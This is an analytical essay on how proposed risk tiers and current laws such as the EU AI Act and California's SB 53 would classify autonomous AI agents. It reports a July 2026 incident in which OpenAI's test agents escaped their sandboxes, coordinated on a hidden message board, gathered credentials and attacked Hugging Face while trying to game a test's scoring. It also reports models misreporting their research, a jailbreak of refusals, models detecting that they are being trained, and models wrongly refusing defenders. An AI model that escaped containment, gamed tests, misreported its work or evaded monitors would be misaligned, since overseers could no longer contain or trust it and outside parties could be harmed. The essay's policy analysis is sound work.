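Agent software can move a general model from RT-2 to RT-3 without changing the model. OpenAI's o3 was close to RT-3 from the start. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put o3 in RT-2 because it reasoned at a human level, answered PhD-level science questions and was very general. FLI gave no reason for treating it as weak in autonomy.

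Four days earlier, OpenAI had released Deep research, which takes a question, searches the web unsupervised for up to half an hour and returns a finished report. FLI's proposal cites it as a sign of rapid progress. Deep research ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further for browsing, so FLI could fairly treat it as a separate system. But the o3 released in April could itself search the web, run code and read files within a single task, and METR ran it inside agent software and measured a time horizon of almost two hours. By then o3, as OpenAI sold it, arguably had all three properties.

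### How a passive model becomes an agent

Suppose an office manager wants to cancel every software subscription that nobody has used for three months. A model that only answers questions can explain how to do this. To make it do the work, a programmer writes a short program around it:

1. The program sends the model the goal and a description of three tools. One lists the subscriptions, one shows when people last logged in, and one cancels a subscription.
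2. The model replies with text that asks for the list.
3. The program, which is ordinary code, recognizes the request, fetches the list and adds it to the text so far.
4. The program sends the longer text back to the model, which now asks for the login records of the first product.
5. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished, or until the program reaches a limit that the programmer set.

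At each step the model still turns one text into another. Its weights stay the same, and the program accesses the billing account on its behalf. If the text gets too long, the program can have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, so the agent can work for days. Aguirre (2024) noted in *Close the Gates* that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". The core of mini-SWE-agent, a published coding agent, is about a hundred lines long.

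The loop doesn't help much if the model is unreliable. In 2023 hobbyists put GPT-4 into a program called AutoGPT, and it often repeated the same steps without making progress. This explains why Keep the Future Human lists GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, even though Aguirre counts any system that can easily be made to work alone as autonomous. Putting GPT-4 in a loop was easy, but few people could get it to finish a long job. "Easily be made to work alone" therefore has to mean that the resulting agent succeeds, in which case a model becomes autonomous mostly by becoming more competent. Aguirre doesn't rate o3's autonomy, but on this reading o3 was probably an RT-3 system before anyone built a product from it.

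Both wordings cause problems with the duties that apply before training. Under FLI's wording, the company that writes the agent software creates the RT-3 system. But that company trains nothing, so it never needs an approved safety plan, and only the deployment duty applies. Under Aguirre's, OpenAI would have needed the plan before training o3, when it could only guess how well the finished model would work in a loop. Requiring a plan based on that guess seems better than requiring none, even if some of the models never become good agents.

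### Open-weight models

Other people can retrain an open-weight model as well as build software around it, and its developer has no control over what they add.

Faraday, an agent that reconstructs experiments from published papers, is one example. Inherent, a London company with about a dozen employees, built it. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Faraday runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model that Inherent trained further on long chains of actions. Faraday plans the work and leaves the coding to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Codex. Inherent trained it with the weaker GPT-5.4-mini in that role, then swapped in the stronger model without retraining anything. On Inherent's own test of 310 tasks, Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. That result warrants some caution, but it shows that Qwen's developer could have learned little about Faraday by testing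 Qwen alone.

A regulator could make "easily" precise by giving evaluators a fixed budget, say one month and $100,000, and rating each model by the best agent they manage to build from it. Neither FLI nor Aguirre proposes this. The rating would go out of date as agent software improved. The developer of a closed model could retest and restrict it, but nobody can recall an open model, so an open model would need a safety margin at release.

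With such a margin, nearly every strong general open-weight model would fall in RT-3, and FLI's version of the rules would in effect ban its release. That would hurt defenders. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the leading American models refused to process the data that Hugging Face needed to analyze, because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which also let it keep the attackers' data on its own machines.

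### The leading systems of late 2026

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading systems 15 unsolved scientific problems prepared by ten specialists from US national laboratories. Four of the systems were Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and Claude Fable 5) and two were OpenAI's (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). The other three were the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each system had powerful computers, the internet, unlimited time and up to five restarts per problem.

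Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 papers met every condition the problems' authors had set. About 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, usually because the system described work it had not done. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers that passed the check, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the other six systems' papers passed. Astra was also the judge, so its own score deserves some suspicion. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but only about two-thirds of the time with those on quality.

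A regulator could use this test and others from 2026 to argue that such systems are, or are not, strong in each property.

| Property | Evidence that it is strong | Evidence that it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Systems worked on research problems for hours. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. | Somebody has to check the work, since most of the papers misreported it. |
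| Generality | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each identified the likely author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, a task far from coding or physics. | In 2025 GPT-5 could not retain what it learned between sessions. |
| Intelligence | The best models beat the average human chemist on more than 2,700 questions. | Leading models scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers. |

The attack figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes the sketchbook. A historian confirmed its attribution from the handwriting and travel descriptions. The chemistry and astrophysics results are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

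Intelligence is the hardest property to judge. FLI called o3 intelligent because it could answer difficult science questions, and by that standard all nine systems qualify. They are also general and at least easy to make autonomous, so all nine belong in RT-3 under Aguirre's wording, and most probably do under FLI's.

A stricter regulator might require expert performance on whole research projects, which none of the nine showed. With only autonomy and generality, the nine would drop to RT-2. But o3 would fail the same standard, so FLI's example of an RT-2 model would fall to RT-1, alongside AlphaFold. A system that can break into a company's network would need only registration before training because its physics papers are poor. FLI is unlikely to want that, so the looser standard seems closer to its purpose.

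### Finer tiers within RT-3

If nearly every leading system is in RT-3, the tiers separate these systems from narrow tools and weaker chatbots but don't help an official decide which of two leading systems needs more attention. In April 2026, for instance, GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, or slightly worse. The two systems had the same three properties, but Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 and relied on it to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. Transformer reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way past those refusals. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

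Scoring autonomy, generality and intelligence more finely would not capture this difference. Finer tiers would be more useful if they depended on what a system may do and what restrains it. A possible set, which neither FLI nor Aguirre has proposed, would look like this:

| Sub-tier | What the system may do | Duty before use |
|---|---|---|
| RT-3a | Work on one customer's files, with a person approving anything that affects outsiders | A bound on the risk of major harm, and complete logs |
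| RT-3b | Act on a list of outside services without approval | The same, plus independent tests of the safeguards and live monitoring |
| RT-3c | Act without such limits, or join other agents freely | Formal proof |

Some evidence suggests that restraints matter this much. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often the model behind it tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

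The sub-tiers have two weaknesses. First, an agent that can break through its limits doesn't belong in RT-3a, whatever its developer intended, so evaluators would have to try to break those limits before classifying it. Second, the lower two sub-tiers would license systems that FLI's rule currently bans until somebody can prove them safe. FLI would probably call this giving up, but a law that banned every leading product would face enormous pressure to define the three properties so that none of those products qualified. Graduated duties that companies can meet would create less pressure to distort the definitions.

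### Aguirre's case for tools

The alternative is to stop powerful general models from becoming agents. Aguirre argues that little would be lost, partly because human experts can do the work. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist, because the world already has physicists and can give them better tools. He admits that cures would arrive more slowly and that this is a real drawback. But he thinks waiting is safer than rushing because it is reversible. If AGI turns out to have benefits that tools cannot provide, people can build it later, once they know how to control it, and almost everyone will still get those benefits.

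The argument for waiting is strong if rushing carries a serious chance of disaster, but people who are ill now and won't live long enough would miss the benefits. Aguirre also raises a problem for his own case for narrow tools in a note about driverless cars. He says a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to be reliable enough, even though driving seems like a narrow task. If other safety-critical jobs are similar, good narrow tools will tend to become general.

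He thinks tools are probably manageable, provided they remain comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. By late 2026, the leading systems had gone well past that level.

He briefly suggests that developers could keep a general expert passive by training "myopic" models that are deliberately bad at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. But a useful adviser has to answer such questions. If somebody asks a model which command to type next, types it, and pastes in the result, they are already running the loop described above with the model. A programmer can then replace the person with code. A model that couldn't be used this way would have to refuse to advise on the next step of almost any practical job, and few customers would pay for that.

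The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, then stop. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs for errors. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do anything people asked of it, and even speed up AI research, without any one system having a long-term goal. People would set the goals and choose between competing plans.

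Drexler's design counters the claim that advanced AI has to be an agent, because each piece can be superhuman at its task without having goals beyond it. Contrary to what he pictured, most AI services now run on a handful of general models with different instructions, so the translator and the circuit designer may be copies of the same model. The limits on each service then depend on replaceable software around the model.

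### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known argument against this approach in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was responding to the suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user.

Part of his argument is economic. An agent can act at once, while a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow, expensive and not always available. For example, in 2016 Google used AI to recommend cooling settings to its data center operators. By 2018 it had let the software control the cooling directly, within safety limits, because carrying out the recommendations took the operators too much effort.

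The other part concerns intelligence. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and where to use its computation. These choices are all actions, so Branwen expected agents to beat tools even at answering questions. FLI's example of a passive expert, o3, supports him. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps, trying one approach and abandoning another, before answering. It got much of its skill by learning to choose actions, though the actions were only steps of reasoning.

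Drexler could reply to the second part that a program can choose what to compute next without having goals in the outside world, just as a chess program chooses which moves to examine. It stops choosing when the task ends. This seems right for a well-defined task with a fixed budget. It is less reassuring for a system that has learned to persist at any task, since the habit may carry over when somebody gives it tools.

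Aguirre would reply to the economic part of Branwen's argument by saying that it describes a market without rules. Strict liability would make agents expensive, and the safe harbor for passive systems would make tools cheap. That could work for companies that fear lawsuits, but governments, criminals and companies in other countries would still have the same reasons to prefer agents.

A more practical reply is that more unsupervised work didn't produce better science in the Carnegie Mellon test. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent 19.5 hours on an average problem and did badly, while Astra's median was 1.3 hours. A research group that checked each step might well do better than one that let an agent run overnight.

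So far, though, the market has mostly borne out Branwen's view. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until somebody could credibly make them safe, and concludes that society has not done so. Companies sell agents because customers want finished work. A ban on making general models autonomous would therefore have to withstand pressure from developers' own customers as well as from competing developers.

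### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to remove agency during training rather than rely on limits added later. He founded LawZero, a non-profit whose backers include FLI, to build what he calls a Scientist AI. LawZero divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and wants to limit the first two and raise the third. This division is more useful than FLI's single property of autonomy because it separates affordances, which someone can add in an afternoon with agent software, from goal-directedness, which can come from training and remains after the tools are taken away.

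The design centers on a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the formal argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They worry about implicit agency, meaning unspecified goals that a system picks up because its training rewards results.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the two main safeguards. First, the training data separates facts from claims. When a website says that a bank is about to fail, the Predictor learns that somebody wrote this and has to explain why, instead of learning to imitate the writer. Second, the training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank and so come true, and a system rewarded for such successes might learn to make self-fulfilling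 forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues argue that to cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to give dishonest answers that fit together across many separate questions. Training does not push it toward such answers, and it penalizes each wrong probability. They conclude that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, and that greater accuracy makes it safer.

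The results so far are mostly theoretical, and the argument depends on assumptions that LawZero has proposed experiments to test. Its researchers have also published an experiment on ordinary open-weight language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could easily detect when somebody had disturbed their internal calculations, and where. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. It could then behave well in training and differently afterwards. That possibility is a reason to want something like the Predictor, but the experiment provides no evidence that the Predictor works.

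LawZero says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters most for the tiers. Suppose a program lists three possible actions and queries the Predictor for the probability that each will achieve a goal. The answers are 20%, 60% and 35%, so the program takes the second action and queries the Predictor again. The Predictor has no goals, but the combination is an agent, and it gets better as the Predictor gets more accurate. LawZero would add a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Without a guarantee that nobody could remove the guardrail, the Predictor would be RT-2 under FLI's wording and RT-3 under Aguirre's.

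LawZero also wants the Scientist AI to supervise other companies' agents and block harmful actions. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a weaker filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt, and that if the filter is equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted agent. A company might still use the agent because it already has it and its customers want things done, but it would have to pay for two frontier systems to run one agent, and LawZero's initial funding was $30 million.

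### Systems made of several parts

Aguirre cites Drexler's design as an example of the composite systems he accepts as Tool AI. In such a system, only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable.

The tiers don't handle systems built from separate parts well. Such a system could combine twenty passive expert models in different fields, a mediocre general model that decides which of them to ask, and a scheduling program that runs all day without supervision. Each part is strong in one property and belongs in RT-1. Together they can do expert work in twenty fields unsupervised, which is probably enough for RT-3. The regulator can rate the whole system if one company assembles it, but if twenty-two companies each sell one part over the internet and a customer connects them, every seller has met its duties and only the customer is responsible for the RT-3 system. Faraday is a small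 version of this, since it combined Inherent's planner with OpenAI's coding model and the two companies were under different rules.

A composite can still be safer than one large model if its parts are separate. Drexler argued that developers could prevent collusion among powerful systems by giving them different designs and tasks and limiting communication between them. A regulator could check for all three measures. Copies of a single model that share a communication channel have none of these protections.

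Copies can also do things as a group that a test of one would miss. If each agent has a small chance *p* of finding a flaw in its surroundings, the chance that at least one of *n* agents finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a single agent finds the flaw, is one in a thousand, a test of one agent will almost certainly find nothing. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 70%, and if they can send each other messages, the discovery then reaches all of them.

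### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran large numbers of agents in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. The agents found ways around both restrictions. They set up a message board inside a service they all shared, used it to pool their discoveries, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face.

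Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of one agent's discovery, hundreds of them were using it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

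The agents were trying to cheat on the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to obtain the expected answers but wrongly concluded that the scoring program would reject those answers, so they looked for information about the scoring. Nothing suggests that they had a larger plan, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

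The incident fits Aguirre's account of control fairly well. Agents gathered passwords and access because these helped them reach a trivial goal. Their skill, range and persistence all contributed, and a passive model with the same knowledge could not have done it. But some agents left the board because they judged the activity unethical. Another hesitated, unsure whether it had permission, until a second agent posted "GO", which it took as authorization.

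It is harder to say which duty would have stopped it. The internal model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and showed every sign of being highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Probably not, given the model's size | None |
| Registration before training (RT-2) | Yes, if OpenAI had persuaded regulators that the model lacked a property | The authorities would have known that the model existed |
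| Approved safety and security plan before training (RT-3) | Yes | Possibly stronger isolation, monitoring and a rule for when to stop |
| Proof or safety case before deployment (RT-3) | Only if internal testing counts as deployment | A proof requirement would have prevented the tests |
| Strict liability | Yes, unless the model qualified for a safe harbor | Hugging Face could have claimed damages without proving fault |

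The safety plan is the only one of these that clearly applied in time and could have helped. It might still have failed, since OpenAI had tested its sandboxes and believed they worked, and a regulator reading the plan in the spring would have had little reason to disagree. Its requirements for what to do once something went wrong would have been more useful. The first message between agents appeared on 12 May, during training, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed both such messages and forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists them among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

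A plan could have required OpenAI to stop at the first unauthorized message and tell the authorities. It could also have required OpenAI to monitor the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors for this but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitors for comparable work. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

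Neither FLI nor Aguirre has a separate rule for testing, although their tiers depend on it. In some tiers, both versions require national authorities or independent auditors to attack a system before deployment. Whether they or the developer run the attack, making it realistic may mean switching off some of the safeguards that customers get. The most dangerous moment can therefore come between the two checkpoints, after training begins and before the developer applies to deploy. A third checkpoint would help, where the developer shows that its test environment can contain a large group of cooperating agents, not only one. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee this with their current systems.

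An investigation after each failure would also give regulators evidence they now lack. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior but not the quality of the safeguards or of OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out which training caused such behavior and whether the developer's fix addresses it, and that this could take weeks or months. A license could require the developer to give investigators the access they need and to wait until they finish before restarting the tests.

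## What laws in force use as triggers

No law in force bases its requirements on how many of the three properties an AI system has. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model must first be general-purpose, its training computation is then used as evidence of capability, and officials can consider autonomy in individual cases.

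### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to FLI's definition of generality, but it also requires some competence. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, and the European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a precise list was not feasible. The Commission uses a proxy instead. A model normally qualifies if it used more than 10²³ FLOP in training and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

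The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it only does well at transcribing speech, or at playing chess or video games. MuZero would therefore probably fall outside these rules, although FLI puts it in RT-2.

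The guidelines are not binding, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could still dispute what counts as a wide range of tasks. But the answer matters less than under the three-property test, because the basic duties are fairly light. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

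### Systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including by attacking them to find failures, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers don't need a license. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

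High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

The Commission expects this level of ability to change as models improve. FLI compares systems with human experts, whose abilities change much more slowly. A model as good as o3 will therefore always count as intelligent under FLI's test, but in Europe it could in principle leave the class once newer models overtake it. The moving standard keeps regulators focused on the newest models, whose risks they know least about. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as useful for that purpose after a better model comes out.

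Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computation in advance, so under the guidelines they are to estimate the total before the main training run begins. This is much like registration in RT-2, and it avoids the early guess about autonomy that RT-3 requires.

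The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It carries the burden of proof and can submit test results, forecasts of the model's abilities and details of the tools it expects the model to use. The duties continue while the Commission decides and stop if it agrees, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A developer can't support this argument by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission regards a filter against dangerous requests as a way to fulfill the duties, not as grounds for exemption. Safeguards don't exempt a developer under the three-property count either, but the Oxford group would let a developer move down a tier by adding them.

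### Weighing seven criteria

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the seven criteria listed in *Annex XIII*, of which Prighter publishes an unofficial copy.

| Criterion | Closest part of the three-property scheme |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | None |
| Quality or size of the training data | None |
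| Training computation, or its cost, duration or energy use | Compute cap |
| Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | Generality, in part |
| Test results, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and its tools | All three properties |
| Reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users | None |
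| Number of registered end users | None |

One criterion therefore covers autonomy, generality and intelligence together. The Act assigns no weights, and *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment". The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

Suppose two companies each train a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One model is an agent that does expert work for days without supervision but has only 200 business users. The other is a mediocre chatbot with 40,000 business users. Under the three-property test, the agent falls in RT-3 and the chatbot in RT-1. The criteria in Annex XIII would give the Commission some support for designating the agent for its abilities, the chatbot for its reach, both or neither.

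Because of this flexibility, a developer that wants to avoid designation can't calculate how much autonomy is too much. The Commission also has to decide separately on every such model, probably against its developer's opposition. After a model is designated, its developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then present new reasons.

Counting the properties would be more predictable than an overall assessment if regulators could measure them, but without agreed tests the count also depends on judgment. An overall assessment handles borderline systems better. Officials could designate the system that scored 69 out of 100 on every property and treat access to tools as a danger in itself. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre concedes that no existing definition will get everyone to agree on whether AGI exists. The Commission can act without settling that question, provided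 companies and courts accept its judgment.

More precise criteria seem unlikely soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has set up a group of experts to advise on classifying models. The guidelines allow for benchmarks to be used to identify general-purpose models in future, but for now the Commission considers a compute threshold the most suitable method.

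### Narrow tools, agent software and internal models

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can apply it only to general-purpose models, so it could not use the annex to designate a narrow virology model, however dangerous. FLI's version of RT-1 would at least require an audit of such a model.

The Act regulates agent software mostly through the developer of the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company becomes responsible as a model provider only if it modifies the model with more than a third of the original training computation. Writing a loop around a model takes no training, so it doesn't meet that threshold. Inherent did retrain the model it used for Faraday, but its team of a dozen probably didn't use a third of the original computation, so the model duties would mostly stay with Qwen's developer. Aguirre's wording similarly makes the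 original developer responsible for what others can easily add. The agent itself must still follow the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which may impose duties on the company that built it.

For a model with systemic risk, the developer must assess the risks continuously, from the main training run until people stop using the model. The Commission expects the assessment to cover autonomous abilities and use in agents. Continuous assessment avoids the gap between training and deployment in the three-property scheme, at least for models that a company plans to sell.

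The Act's coverage of purely internal models is less clear. Its definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission counts a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it sells. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act didn't apply to the internal research model in the Hugging Face attack, but it couldn't argue the same for GPT-5.6 Sol.

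Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the basic documentation duties, unless their model has systemic risk. The European rules are still far more lenient than RT-2, since developers can publish a model without approval from European officials, while RT-2 would require every country to approve an open release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the classification already makes a practical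 difference.

One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act doesn't make this a general rule, since it has no equivalent of an RT-3 license.

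If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

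The European Commission seems to prefer persuasion. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission plans to continue technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when discussions are insufficient. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would defend a contested classification in court.

### An aging threshold

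EU legislators chose the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 2023, when very few models had reached it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold was still in the law after its July 2026 revision.

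Better algorithms weaken this threshold, as they do the compute caps, while cheaper hardware brings unremarkable models above it. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would remove many of them, but it would also exempt more models that are highly capable but efficiently trained. The Commission would then have to rely more on designation under Annex XIII. Keeping the threshold low and letting developers argue for exceptions is safer, although it means more paperwork for companies whose models are no longer near the frontier.

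### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It has two triggers:

- **Computation.** A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer.
- **Revenue.** A large frontier developer is one that has trained such a model, or started to, and whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

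Under SB 53, a developer that meets the computation trigger has some duties, and one that also meets the revenue trigger has more. The law also includes generality, because it defines a foundation model as one designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It doesn't require anyone to measure autonomy or compare the model's competence with that of human experts.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used a $100 million threshold for the cost of computation instead of a revenue threshold. Illinois' SB 315 uses the same kinds of trigger.

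The California and New York threshold is ten times the European one and equals the upper limit of Aguirre's safe harbor for systems trained with little computation. A general model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore fall below the threshold in both states and be exempt from Aguirre's strict liability, but the EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

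In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for going further and basing frontier regulation mainly on the company that develops the models. The trigger would be something such as the company's annual spending on AI research and development.

Like the compute caps, a trigger based on training computation doesn't count what a model gains from longer reasoning or later improvements. Much of the risk also comes from what a company does across all its models, including how it protects its secrets and uses AI internally. Finally, a spending threshold spares small companies and universities, which would struggle to pay for compliance.

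The Hugging Face attack supports the second argument. OpenAI's duties would have applied whether or not it planned to sell the internal model, and nobody would have had to decide whether that model was autonomous enough to trigger them. A regulator could have examined how the company isolated its tests, monitored its agents and responded to warnings. Such checks suit failures that involve several models and many copies of each.

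Revenue is a worse trigger than spending for this purpose. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors but had no revenue would not count as a large developer under SB 53, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. It would have only the lighter duties triggered by computation. A trigger based on research spending would identify it immediately.

Neither measure does much about small developers. Inherent and the universities that make most biological tools would probably fall below both thresholds. If training a dangerous model gets cheap enough, a threshold that exempts small organizations will also exempt the dangerous ones.

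Open-weight models also make it harder to regulate by developer. Suppose a large company releases a model's weights, and a small company removes the safeguards and adds agent software. The large company was subject to the rules when it trained the model, but only the small company can supervise the modified copy, and it is below the threshold. Regulating by developer therefore works best while the most dangerous systems remain expensive and under their developers' control. It could supplement a rule based on a system's properties, which would still apply to an unusually capable system from a small company.

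### China's grading factors

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by a national standards committee in September 2025, proposes grading risk by application setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Only level of intelligence closely matches one of the three properties. Application setting covers what the system is for, which a count of those properties ignores, and scale of use is similar to reach in Annex XIII. A mediocre system could therefore receive a high risk grade because it helps run a power network that millions of people use.

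The framework is non-binding guidance with no penalties of its own, though officials may draw on it when they write standards or regulations. China's binding rules use other triggers. For example, its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how autonomous the underlying model is.

### Four systems under three rules

The passive model in the table is hypothetical. A large American company trained it with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it gives expert answers in most fields. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the rough estimate given earlier, which comes from press reports.

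| System | Three-property test | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | RT-1 | Not a general-purpose model | Not covered |
| Driverless taxi that matches expert drivers | RT-2 | Possibly a high-risk system because of its use | Not covered |
| Passive general expert model, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | RT-2 by FLI's wording; RT-3 by Aguirre's if it is easy to make autonomous | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
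| GPT-6 Astra, about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | RT-3 | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with the extra duties for large developers |

AlphaFold gets a tier only under the three-property test, which counts expertise even in a narrow system. The other two rules apply only to general systems. Excluding AlphaFold is the more sensible result, but these rules would also exclude a narrow virology model.

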